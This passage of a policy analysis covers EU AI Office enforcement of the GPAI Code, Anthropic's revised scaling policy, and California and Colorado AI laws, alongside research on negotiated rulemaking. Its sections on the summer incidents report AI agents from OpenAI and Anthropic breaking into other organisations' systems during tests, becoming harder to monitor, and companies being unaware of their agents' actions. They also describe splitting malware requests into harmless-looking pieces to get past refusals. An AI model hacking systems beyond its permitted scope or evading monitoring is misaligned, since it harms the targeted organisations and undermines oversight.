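The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler. Mondaq's date of 29 August can't be right, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that the office had already sent them. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) places her post on the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

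A request for information has more force than an informal question, though it doesn't accuse the company of anything. According to Mondaq, the office must state the legal basis, the purpose and a deadline. If a provider of a general-purpose model ignores the request or gives a misleading answer, it risks the same maximum fine as it would for breaching its main duties. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate the model and require changes.

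The requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content come closest to showing a breach. The duty is to publish, so a missing summary is normally a failure to comply, not just a lack of evidence. A company could still argue that its model was on the EU market before August 2025, which gives it until August 2027 to comply, or that the rules do not cover its model.

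Even if all these companies had broken the law, that would be weak evidence about the Code. Only 22 companies had signed any of it by September, so at least nine of the recipients had not, and probably many more. Signatories are also more likely to have joined the informal talks, and these recipients had not joined them.

According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said the safety requests concerned how companies use outside experts to test models and how they monitor models after release. Not receiving a request does not mean that a developer passed a review. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission left out some developers because it had already been in close contact with them.

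### Questions about the summer's incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories of the full Code, disclosed in July 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and Anthropic's models gained access to the systems of three organisations. The incidents raised questions about whether the companies had assessed the risk properly and whether they had reported the incidents fully and on time.

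A Commission official told Reuters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission of the incidents before they became public (*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, 2026). That doesn't establish that the companies met the Code's deadlines, which run from when a company learns that its model was involved. The Commission has not published when either company learned this.

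By November Virkkunen was less satisfied. She told ECO that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. This seriously weakens a reporting duty, because a company can report every incident it knows about and still miss many others. Judging companies by their number of reports would therefore favor the developer with the weakest monitoring.

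According to Virkkunen, the AI Office sent both companies further questions on Friday 6 November, asking how many incidents had happened and which had occurred in Europe. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that the office also asked about claims that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. That last question is probably the most useful for judging compliance, since a good answer would have to describe something a company did differently.

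Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed sources, says the Commission sent its questions about the incidents in October. Virkkunen's date is more reliable because she was describing her own department's letters only three days after they went out. The confusion may have arisen because in October the press identified the two companies as recipients of the earlier requests, as in AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The Commission received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

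On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Formal proceedings would mean that the Commission had serious questions, but it would still have to prove a breach before fining a company for it.

It would also have to show that the Act applies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree, because the incidents happened during testing and the Act has exemptions for research. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 helps that argument because it requires providers to deal with systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use.

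### Checking what companies claim

So far the Commission has mostly collected companies' own statements. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about things like evaluation results and the computing power used in training. They also want the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market.

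The Commission is working on one of these gaps by building secure environments in which to test the most advanced models itself, and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). If a developer reported that its model refuses 99% of requests for help with a cyberattack, the office could run its own requests and compare the results. Such tests would reveal less about internal matters, such as whether managers overruled a safety team. For those, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a secure channel through which people who work with providers can report violations to the office.

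The AI Office also has reasons to start with talks. A company may admit a weakness sooner to an official who is trying to fix it than to one preparing a fine, and the office needs to learn how these companies work. But *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, who expects the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years. If companies conclude that every problem leads only to another questionnaire, the threat of a fine will deter them much less.

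### How the Taskforce reads vague measures

Before anyone can score a company against a measure, someone has to decide what the measure requires. For the GPAI Code, much of this interpretation happens in the Signatory Taskforce, whose purpose, according to the European Commission, is the coherent application of the Code. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the Taskforce dealt with two safety questions that the Code leaves fairly open.

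The signatory taskforce has discussed how to monitor a model after release. CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports the AI Office's view that analysing real use can add to earlier tests. For example, a model may refuse to write malicious software in testing, but users might discover that it will write the same program in ten harmless-looking pieces. A developer might notice this by studying patterns of use, but probably won't if it waits for complaints.

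Digital Magazin concludes that a company that tests its models only before release no longer meets the Commission's expectations, but Measure 3.5 of the Code already required continued monitoring. CADE's summary describes analysing how models are used as potentially helpful, but doesn't establish that every signatory must do it in a particular way. A researcher could reasonably score whether a company monitors its models after release, but should be more cautious about marking it down for using a method other than analysis of use.

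The meeting also covered marginal-risk clauses, which some companies include in their safety frameworks. These clauses let a developer go ahead with a more dangerous model if a competitor has already released a comparably unsafe one, on the reasoning that the extra harm is small. If criminals can already get 90% of the help they want from a rival's model, withholding one that offers 95% may protect few people.

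This reasoning is weak because several developers can use it in turn. The rival can answer the 95% model with one that offers 100%, and each release adds only 5 points to what was already available. If the original limit was 50%, both companies have gone far beyond it in small steps.

The AI Office says companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. This is stricter than leaving the matter to each company, but "exceptional" is vague, and a developer in a close race might always consider its circumstances exceptional. Digital Magazin reports that companies will have to document which rival model they are comparing theirs with, and that the office can reject the evidence. CADE's summary doesn't mention those details, and Digital Magazin adds that the office has not yet presented a final method for judging such claims.

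These readings don't amend the Code, and a court could reject them. Companies still have good reason to follow them, because the office that offers them also decides whom to investigate. The readings make vague measures easier to apply, but the process lets the regulated companies discuss the measures' meaning with the regulator first. The office published a report of the July meeting on 3 August, so outsiders can check both the companies' and the office's conduct against it. The office would help outsiders more by publishing each reading with one case that satisfies the measure and one that doesn't.

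### When a company rewrites its own promise

A company can drop a promise without breaking it by revising the policy that contains it, as Anthropic did in February 2026. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic had promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It removed that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, and no longer commits to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

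Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were advancing quickly. The company also argued that if only careful developers stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also commits the company to publishing safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

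This argument is partly convincing. If one of five equally advanced developers stops, the others may still release almost the same models at almost the same time, with one fewer cautious company building them. A promise that a company doesn't expect to keep is also worse than an honest statement of what it will do.

But a promise to pause matters most when a company would lose the most by pausing, which is when rivals are close. The new condition therefore removes the promise when outsiders would most want to rely on it. Anthropic could also have foreseen competition in 2023, when it received credit for making the promise. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, welcomed the emphasis on transparency but worried that danger could now rise gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm.

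The change also exposes a weakness in scoring companies against their policies. Suppose Anthropic trained a model without adequate safeguards while a rival was level with it. This would seriously breach the 2023 text but wouldn't break a pause promise in the 2026 text. Researchers should therefore keep dated copies and score a company against both its original and current promises. Under the four tests, a rewrite leaves the compliance rate at 100% but counts as a failure to maintain the original promise.

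Anthropic's promises to others are harder to rewrite than its own policy. In Seoul it agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep severe risks below its thresholds, with no exception for having a close competitor. The new policy is hard to reconcile with that promise, although companies set their own thresholds and nobody enforces them. The GPAI Code does have a regulator, the AI Office. If Anthropic defended a risky release in Europe by pointing to a rival's model, the AI Office could ask what made the circumstances exceptional.

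## How legislatures and voters undo or replace agreements

A code may not last even if every signatory keeps its promises, because people who never took part in the talks can change the law around it. The companies, charities and officials who agree on a code can't promise how legislators will vote, and a legislature can't stop its successor from repealing its laws. In July 2026, EU legislators removed the Commission's power to give codes general validity, and they didn't need the consent of the GPAI Code's signatories to do it.

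It is mostly good that legislatures and voters can undo or replace these agreements, because the participants who negotiate them are largely self-selected, while legislators answer to everyone who can vote. But this also gives a party that loses in one forum a reason to try another.

### Moving to another forum

A forum here is any body that can make or unmake a rule, such as a regulator, a state legislature, Congress, a court or the electorate. Moving to another forum pays when:

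*chance of winning there × value of winning > cost of trying*

Suppose a rule would cost a few companies a total of $50 million a year for ten years. Overturning it would be worth $500 million to them, so a $100 million campaign with a 40% chance of success is a good investment, with an expected gain of $200 million before expenses. If keeping the rule were worth the same $500 million to a million consumers, each would have only $500 at stake. By Olson's argument, companies will therefore find it easier than the public to move a dispute to another forum.

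The option of turning to a legislature or to voters affects negotiations before anyone uses it, because it gives a party a better alternative to agreeing. A company that expects to win in Congress will concede less in state negotiations.

Public-interest groups change forums too. The privacy advocates who left the American facial-recognition talks hoped to do better with legislators.

### California's SB 813

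California legislators dismantled a plan for private, multi-stakeholder regulators before any existed. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill on how long occupational therapists must keep patients' records, but in March he replaced the whole text (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The new version would have required the state's Attorney General to designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" (MROs) to set safety standards and certify the AI models and applications that met them.

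Certification would have been a defence in court, so a person injured by a certified model could have won damages only by proving intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for the bill's first hearing, described this as "near total immunity". In one of its examples, a company notices serious faults in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The family could hold neither the company nor the developer liable.

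The staff also worried that MROs would compete for clients by lowering their standards. Each MRO would audit its own independence from the industry, and the Attorney General could not modify its plan. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, hoped to become an MRO and estimated that only a handful of bodies would qualify.

Industry and consumer groups both opposed the bill, for nearly opposite reasons. TechNet, a technology trade association, feared that MROs would underrepresent industry. A coalition of technology-policy and children's groups objected to handing public authority to private bodies. The Consumer Attorneys of California made the most persuasive objection, which was that a court can already consider a company's compliance with good safety standards, so the immunity would matter most when the standards were bad.

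Supporters could reply that developers need a reward for submitting to a voluntary inspection. McNerney agreed to reduce the reward to a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would assume a certified developer had taken due care unless the evidence showed otherwise. The committee approved the amended bill 10–0, but another committee held it back in May 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

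McNerney revived SB 813 in January 2026 with no presumption. The new version would put a state commission in charge of designating "independent verification organizations" (IVOs) to assess AI systems. TechNet now complained that the plan "lacks clear incentives", as quoted in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026).

By July the commission had seven seats, shared among business, academia, civil society, workers, accountants and the Attorney General. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven people could know enough about every industry that uses AI. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) no longer listed the consumer groups that had fought the immunity as registered opponents. In late August legislators dropped the commission as well. The Assembly passed the bill 67 to 6, and no senator voted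 against the final version.

| Version | Who would oversee the private assessors | Effect of a certificate or audit in an injury case |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney General | A complete defence, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Attorney General, with rules on conflicts of interest | A rebuttable presumption that the developer took due care |
| January 2026 | A state commission | None specified |
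| July 2026 | A seven-member commission that also writes standards | Relevant but not conclusive |
| Signed 9 September 2026 | The Government Operations Agency | Relevant but not conclusive |

The signed law no longer includes any immunity or presumption. Under section 8898.4, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm from an AI system. A developer can therefore use a good audit as evidence and an injured person can use a bad one, though courts could probably have considered both without this clause. The law does not make developers liable merely for failing to follow a standard, but an injured person can still bring an ordinary negligence claim.

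Developers don't have to use an IVO. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating IVOs, and it must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. An IVO can take market-rate fees from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This safeguard is limited because a company that dislikes an assessment can hire a different IVO the following year.

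TechNet's question about incentives therefore remains open, and much of the demand for IVOs may have to come from outside SB 813. The White House accord calls for an external auditor or evaluator. Illinois legislators passed a bill in 2026 that requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. According to CIO Dive, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 along with SB 813. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, which could help developers choose an auditor even if SB 813 gives them little reason to hire one.

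### Colorado's AI Act

Stakeholders in Colorado eventually reached an agreement that replaced the state's AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis had signed in May 2024. The Act covered systems that help decide matters such as hiring, loans and housing, rather than frontier models as such. Developers had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and the law required risk assessments and reports to the Attorney General.

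Polis signed the law reluctantly and asked legislators to address the industry's fears, according to Colorado Politics' *Artificial intelligence working group agrees on framework to replace Colorado law* (2026). Within a month, he, the Attorney General and the law's main sponsor had publicly promised to revise it in consultation with industry and others. Companies therefore knew almost from the start that the law might never take effect as written.

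The Colorado General Assembly (2024) created the Colorado Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force and assigned its seats by interest group, including one for an organisation representing people who have experienced algorithmic discrimination. The task force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025) sorted the disputed issues into four groups, from apparent consensus to firm disagreement. Industry and public-interest groups disagreed strongly about what companies should have to do to prevent discrimination, according to Privacy Daily's *Colo. AI Task Force Seeks More Time on Thorny Issues* (2025).

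Some concessions also depended on others. The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Draft AI Impact Task Force Recommendations* explained that stakeholders' willingness to change what companies told the Attorney General could depend on changes to what companies told consumers. Legislators who took only the agreed items would have had little to enact.

They failed to agree on amendments in the regular session of 2025. In a special session that August, several competing bills failed before legislators postponed the law from February to June 2026, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026). Polis then convened a smaller working group, which met in private from October (Clark Hill's *Colorado Working Group Agree on Fix for Controversial Colorado AI Act*, 2026). A venture capitalist and a representative of a community group mediated, and the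 group spent hundreds of hours on liability and enforcement. On 17 March 2026 the governor announced the group's unanimous agreement.

| Step | Did the stakeholders agree? |
|---|---|
| Original law, May 2024 | No; business groups objected and the governor had reservations |
| Task force report, February 2025 | On some changes, but not on the main duties |
| Regular session, 2025 | No |
| Special session, August 2025 | No; legislators agreed only on a delay |
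| Working group, March 2026 | Yes, unanimously, according to the governor |
| Replacement law, May 2026 | Largely; legislators followed the group's text closely, but some supporters wanted stronger protection |

The reported unanimity deserves some caution. The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026) attributes the claim to Polis, who had convened the group. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that members themselves thought the proposal needed more work. Consumer groups may also have concluded that a weaker law was the best they could get, since legislators had already delayed the strong one and the governor wanted to replace it. That is an inference, but a legislator who supported the final bill said something similar, that "some regulation is better than none", as quoted in AM 1460 The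 Answer's *Colorado governor signs AI, jobs legislation* (2026).

Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. It removes the duty of care, the risk-management programmes and the impact assessments, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Instead, businesses must tell people when an automated system will materially influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the business must explain it within 30 days. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human to review the decision, as far as that is commercially reasonable.

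The new law may be more useful than the old one to a job applicant whom an automated system wrongly rejects, because the assessment the old law required of companies would not have led to a review of the decision. But businesses no longer have to look for patterns of discrimination that no single applicant could see.

This agreement didn't end the dispute, because xAI had sued in federal court to block the original law. The Attorney General agreed to postpone enforcement until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, and the court's order also covered any replacement that legislators passed in that session. SB 26-189 is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but a single company could still ask a judge to block what the working group had unanimously supported.

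### Federal pre-emption

In the United States, a valid federal statute can override state law, which is called pre-emption. A company that fails to stop AI laws in Colorado and California can therefore still defeat them in every state at once if it persuades Congress to override them. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban that July.

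President Trump took a different approach in December 2025, issuing an executive order against state AI laws. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge the laws in court, threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money, and called for legislation to pre-empt state AI laws. According to Government Technology, the order singled out Colorado for supposedly requiring companies to alter truthful AI outputs, although no Colorado law contained such language.

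An executive order can make a state statute harder to defend, though it can't repeal one. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026) lists the order among the complications that Colorado businesses faced. The order probably added to the pressure for a rewrite, but it can't be the main cause, because Polis had wanted one since 2024.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. As the Assembly committee's staff describe it, a federal centre would license IVOs, and large frontier developers would have to hire one twice a year to verify compliance. The IVOs would get access to unredacted documents, staff and records, which California's IVOs cannot compel an unwilling developer to give. The centre could refer problems to the US Attorney General.

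A discussion draft has no legal force. Any bill based on it would lapse if Congress hadn't passed it by January 2027, when the members elected in November 2026 take their seats. Its sponsors would then have to start again with a newly elected House and a partly new Senate. State laws stand unless Congress passes a statute that overrides them or a court blocks them.

The argument for a single national rule has some force. TechNet pointed out that Ohio and Connecticut were considering their own versions of SB 813's scheme, and that a developer might face several incompatible sets of "best practices". But the value of pre-emption depends on what replaces the state rules, so it would be a mistake to treat every federal override as deregulation, or to support one before seeing its text. The 2025 ban would have replaced the state rules with nothing, while a federal duty to undergo two outside checks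 a year would require more of developers than SB 813 or SB 53 does.

### The ballot route

In California, anyone who gathers enough signatures can put a proposed statute, called an initiative, on the ballot. If voters approve it, the Legislature normally can't amend it without their consent, unless the initiative itself allows amendments. A company that dislikes an initiative may therefore prefer that the Legislature pass a similar statute, which the company can later lobby to change.

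The property developer Alastair Mactaggart used this preference in 2018. He spent about $3 million on a consumer-privacy initiative, gathered more than 600,000 signatures, and offered to withdraw it if the Legislature passed an acceptable law before the deadline. Legislators passed the California Consumer Privacy Act unanimously on 28 June, the last possible day, and the governor signed it within hours. The statute gave people a right to have their data deleted, which the initiative lacked. But it largely limited private lawsuits to data breaches, while the initiative would have allowed many more. Technology companies disliked the law, but they could ask the Legislature to amend it.

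They soon did, and Mactaggart returned to the ballot in 2020, so the 2018 deal bound neither side for long. Voters approved his Proposition 24, which strengthened the law, created a privacy regulator and allowed only amendments that further its purpose.

Proposition 22, on the same ballot, reversed a rule in AB 5, a 2019 labour law that would have made many app-based drivers employees. Before the Legislature passed it, Uber, Lyft and DoorDash pledged $90 million for a ballot campaign if they couldn't get a compromise, but they didn't get one. Companies then spent about $200 million on the campaign, roughly ten times as much as their opponents.

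About 59% of voters approved Proposition 22, which exempted the companies' drivers from employee status and gave them lesser benefits, including minimum earnings for time spent on trips. Legislators need a seven-eighths majority in each house to amend it. The state's Supreme Court upheld it in 2024.

A reversal is easier to judge than a deal made under threat, because anyone can compare the law before and after the vote. The 2018 initiative never went to a vote, so its influence depended on what companies and legislators thought voters would do. The threat of an initiative works much like a regulator's power to impose a rule, except that anyone who can pay for the signatures can use it.

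Such a threat can lead to a private deal, as it did with the child-safety proposals of 2026. In October 2025 Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or engage in sexual conversation. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, then proposed an initiative on AI and children, and OpenAI filed a rival one. In January 2026 the two announced a joint measure instead, so neither original proposal went to voters.

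Two rivals had negotiated a text, but other AI companies and children's groups had no formal part in writing it. By July 2026 legislators were also considering AB 2023 and SB 1119, which would require companies that operate companion chatbots to undergo annual independent audits. It is hard to credit the ballot proposals with those bills, because the Legislature had passed AB 1064 before either group filed.

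### Correction and money

The case for letting voters overrule an agreement is strongest when the talks excluded people it affects. The Colorado group met in private, and hardly any app users or job applicants could have followed its talks. A referendum on its text would have given them a greater say than any seat for a consumer group could. Voters can also decide questions of value, such as whether people should have a right to have a human make decisions about them, without knowing how to test a model.

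However, voters can't change the text of an initiative, and whoever pays for the signatures usually writes it. A voter who wanted drivers to have more benefits but not employee status could only vote yes or no on the companies' version. Legislative hearings allow more adjustment. Opponents of SB 813 could object to its immunity clause specifically, so the bill lost that clause and the rest survived.

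Heavy spending doesn't guarantee victory. In 2022 gambling companies spent well over $100 million on Proposition 27, which would have legalised online sports betting in California, and more than 80% of voters rejected it. But their opponents, mainly Native American tribes with casinos, also spent heavily. Money is more worrying when only one side has it, as with Proposition 22. A fight over a frontier AI rule could easily be similarly one-sided, because most of the cost would fall on a few developers.

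Spending limits would be hard to impose because American courts treat spending on ballot campaigns as protected speech. Disclosure is more practical, although voters in 2020 could find out who was paying for Proposition 22 and approved it anyway. For AI rules, limiting how firmly initiatives bind later legislatures would probably do more good. If voters had approved a detailed testing rule for chatbots in 2022 and required a seven-eighths vote to amend it, a small minority of legislators could still be blocking changes to tests designed for models that nobody uses any more.

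## What makes consensus possible

Six conditions might help negotiators reach an agreement: a fallback that every side wants to avoid, a firm deadline, few parties with a veto, a neutral drafter, issues the parties can trade, and facts they can check. Each condition has a good argument for it, but also at least one case that doesn't fit.

### Three agreements

The NTIA's talks on mobile apps ran from July 2012 to July 2013 and produced a draft code. Under the code, an app would display a short notice listing which of eight kinds of data it collected, such as location, contacts or health information, and which of eight kinds of recipient got them. Participants agreed to stop revising the text and start testing it. The code covered only disclosure, so an app could collect all eight kinds of data and comply by listing them. Lookout, a mobile-security company, published a notice based on the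 code, but few other developers announced that they had adopted it.

In August 2015 the agency began similar talks on drones, and participants published best practices in May 2016. Under these practices, operators should tell people about flights where practical, keep personal data secure, and get consent before using it to make decisions about someone's job or credit. They should also avoid deliberately filming people who reasonably expect privacy, unless there is a compelling need. Amazon and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, supported the text, but some civil-liberties groups did not. The list of supporters doesn't show how many operators follow the practices.

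The EU's code on AI-generated content is based on legal duties in Article 50 of the AI Act. Companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can detect it, and organisations that publish deepfakes must disclose that they are artificial. Independent chairs began drafting the code in November 2025, and by August 2026 it had more than 180 signatories. Because the Act already required labelling, the drafters mainly had to decide how companies should do it.

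### A bad fallback and a firm deadline

If every side dislikes what will happen if talks fail, each will accept a wider range of texts. Sulphur emissions from a coal-fired power station in Arizona were spoiling views of the Grand Canyon, and in 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed that the station cut them by 70%, averaged over 30 days. Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, reports that this would have cost the owners an estimated $2 billion. Environmental groups wanted a 90% cut averaged over three hours. Neither side liked the EPA's proposal, and after two months of talks they agreed on a 90% cut averaged over a year.

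Companies can reach consensus without the threat of a worse outcome, as they did in the NTIA's talks on apps and drones, where they had no federal privacy rule to fear if the talks failed. Such a threat also doesn't guarantee consensus. The Australian trade associations knew that a regulator could replace their storage code, and still refused the change the regulator wanted.

A deadline stops parties from gaining by dragging out talks only if missing it has consequences for them. California's legislators passed their 2018 privacy law on the last day they could keep a stricter initiative off the ballot. By contrast, the British copyright talks had a deadline of summer 2023, which passed without a code.

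A deadline can also be too short for talks to start. Coglianese notes that the Clinton administration, in a report favouring negotiated rulemaking, warned Congress against deadlines of less than two years because they might rule the procedure out.

### Few vetoes and a neutral drafter

If each party independently has a 90% chance of accepting a draft, five parties will all accept it 59% of the time, but twenty will do so only 12% of the time. The GPAI Code fits this reasoning, since a thousand people took part and none of them could block it.

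Other cases fit less well. The British copyright talks failed even though they had only two main sides. *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* (Freeman and Langbein, 2000) reports that one EPA negotiation succeeded with 31 parties, although the usual advice is 15 to 25. Reaching consensus also depends heavily on what counts as a veto. When interviewers asked participants in such talks what consensus meant, 52% answered unanimity, and 36% described something looser, such as a text people could live with. Under the looser rule, a trade association can object to one clause for the benefit of its members and still accept the whole package.

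Keeping the group small risks lawsuits from people outside it. Five water and irrigation districts that bought electricity from the Arizona power station challenged the Grand Canyon rule, though a court upheld it. Coglianese describes a similar problem with a rule on cleaner petrol. The EPA had negotiated it with the car, oil and renewable-fuel industries and with environmental groups, but not with the companies whose tank trucks carried the fuel. Their trade association sued over its members' liability, and the EPA agreed to revise the rule.

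A neutral drafter can suggest a compromise that neither side wants to be first to offer. The GPAI chairs were neutral, but they could also publish without anyone's consent, so it's unclear from their case how much neutrality helped and how much their final say over the text did. In the mobile-app talks, participants from industry and civil society wrote the text themselves and still agreed on it. The US Education Department is even less neutral, because it drafts the rules, sits on the committee and can act alone if talks fail. Three of its committees have still reached consensus since November 2025.

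### Trades and facts

The Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* describes negotiators weighing their priorities and making trade-offs until they have a draft they can all accept. In the Grand Canyon agreement, the environmental groups got the percentage of sulphur removal they wanted, and the power station's owners got time to repair their equipment because removal was averaged over a year. If a station emits the same amount of sulphur every day before treatment, it can remove 95% on 346 days and nothing on the other 19 and still average 90% for the year, whereas a single breakdown could put it in breach of a three-hour limit.

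The facial-recognition talks also covered several issues, including notice, data security and sharing, but the privacy groups would not trade consent for progress on the others. Freeman and Langbein note that most commentators expect deeply held values to be hard to negotiate over. Adding issues creates more possible trades but has a drawback. In the EPA interviews, people who named many issues and sides rated the process lower, as did those who couldn't name any.

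Checkable facts make consensus easier because measurement can settle disagreements that argument cannot. Freeman and Langbein report that participants in the EPA talks resolved nearly 80% of issues, either through negotiation or with objective data. They treat this as a sign that data matter, but the figure doesn't separate the two, so the share resolved with data could be much smaller.

Some parties also resist when the facts are fairly clear. Storage companies in Australia were already using the tool that their trade associations refused to require. By contrast, the tests for loss of control over frontier models are unsettled, yet the GPAI chairs finished a text on that risk.

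### What studies of negotiated rulemaking found

The best statistical evidence comes from comparing rules that US agencies negotiated with rules they wrote in the ordinary way. These comparisons help assess whether negotiation produces better results, but they offer only indirect evidence about what makes consensus possible.

In the report that helped launch negotiated rulemaking, Harter (1982) blamed the "malaise" of rulemaking on a lack of consensus about how agencies should regulate. Supporters later promised faster rules and fewer lawsuits, and Coglianese tested both promises. By the end of 1996, agencies had announced 67 negotiated rulemakings, of which 35 had produced final rules, 19 were pending, and 13 had been abandoned. He compared the EPA's 12 finished negotiated rules with its other rules. To compare how long the rules took, he used an earlier study of 150 substantial rules.

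| | Negotiated EPA rules | Other EPA rules |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 1,013 days | 1,108 days |
| Median time | 777 days | 872 days |
| Challenged in court | 6 of 12 | 26% of all rules; 35% of significant rules under two major laws |

Counting the EPA's three pending negotiations as if they had all finished at the end of 1996 raises the average time for negotiated rules to 1,129 days and removes the saving. Coglianese also measured time only from the agency's announcement that it would negotiate, which leaves out months of preparation and makes negotiation look faster.

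Philip Harter replied that Coglianese had used the wrong start and end dates and counted an abandoned negotiation as a finished one. According to Freeman and Langbein, Harter calculated that negotiation cut the EPA's rulemaking time by about 32%. With only 12 rules, one case can change the result a lot. The slowest rule, on protecting farmworkers from pesticides, took 2,528 days and lost full consensus when a party walked out. Without that rule, the average falls to about 876 days, a saving of 21%.

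A researcher who wants to know how long successful talks take should leave out such a case, but an agency deciding whether to negotiate should count it, because the agency can't know in advance which talks will fail.

Harter also argued that none of the negotiated rules challenged in court reflected the consensus participants had reached. Coglianese had already pointed to lawsuits by outsiders against rules that the participants had accepted. In a further reply, *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* (2001), Coglianese maintained that none of Harter's criticisms undercut the original findings.

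Court challenges to six of 12 rules are weak evidence that negotiation causes litigation. If the true rate of challenges were 35%, six or more of 12 rules would end up in court about one time in five. The result is much less consistent with the 20% rate that the Clinton administration had claimed for negotiated rules, because at that rate it would happen only about 2% of the time. Coglianese (2002) adds that agencies generally chose easier rules to negotiate, which should have made negotiation look better than it was.

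The main evidence in favour of negotiation comes from interviews with participants. Kerwin and Langbein (1995) interviewed 101 participants in eight EPA negotiations, one of which failed to reach consensus. Their average overall rating was 2.1 on a scale from −5 to +5, and 78% said that the benefits of taking part outweighed the costs. In a second phase, the researchers interviewed about 50 people from six ordinary EPA rulemakings. Freeman and Langbein report that negotiators learned more and were more satisfied with the rules than participants in ordinary rulemakings, but had about the same influence over the agency.

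The sample was weighted towards successful negotiations. Only six of the 101 interviewees came from the failed negotiation, and the researchers dropped the farmworker talks because they had trouble finding participants. Langbein helped run the survey and then co-wrote the article recommending more negotiation, which the EPA supported financially. On one measure in a draft of the second phase, 85% of negotiators and 76% of the others said the benefits at least equalled the costs, a difference that was not statistically significant.

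Coglianese mainly objects that the survey measured what participants thought of the rules, and their satisfaction doesn't establish that the rules were better. Freeman and Langbein reply that acceptance by the people involved is valuable in itself. Their reply is stronger for a voluntary code than for a binding rule, because a company that dislikes a code can refuse to sign it. But the public doesn't take part in the negotiations, and participants can be pleased with a text that does little for anyone else.

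Poorer groups may also do worse. Freeman and Langbein (2000) found that these groups' disadvantages in money and information didn't seem to give richer parties undue influence over outcomes. But Langbein (2002), in *Responsive bureaus, equity, and regulatory negotiation*, concluded that negotiated rules may have more unequal outcomes than conventional ones.

### The cases side by side

The table covers texts on which someone sought agreement with others. It leaves out ordinary bills and guidance that one organisation published as its own. The last column is a rough judgement of how much each text demands and how firmly.

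| Case | Fallback | Decision rule | Drafter | Outcome | Strength of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPAI Code, 2025 | AI Act's duties, perhaps with common rules | Chairs decide | Independent chairs | 22 companies signed all or part | Fairly strict, with exceptions |
| EU code on AI-generated content, 2026 | AI Act's labelling duties, perhaps with common rules | Chairs decide | Independent chairs | Over 180 signatories | Fills in a specific legal duty |
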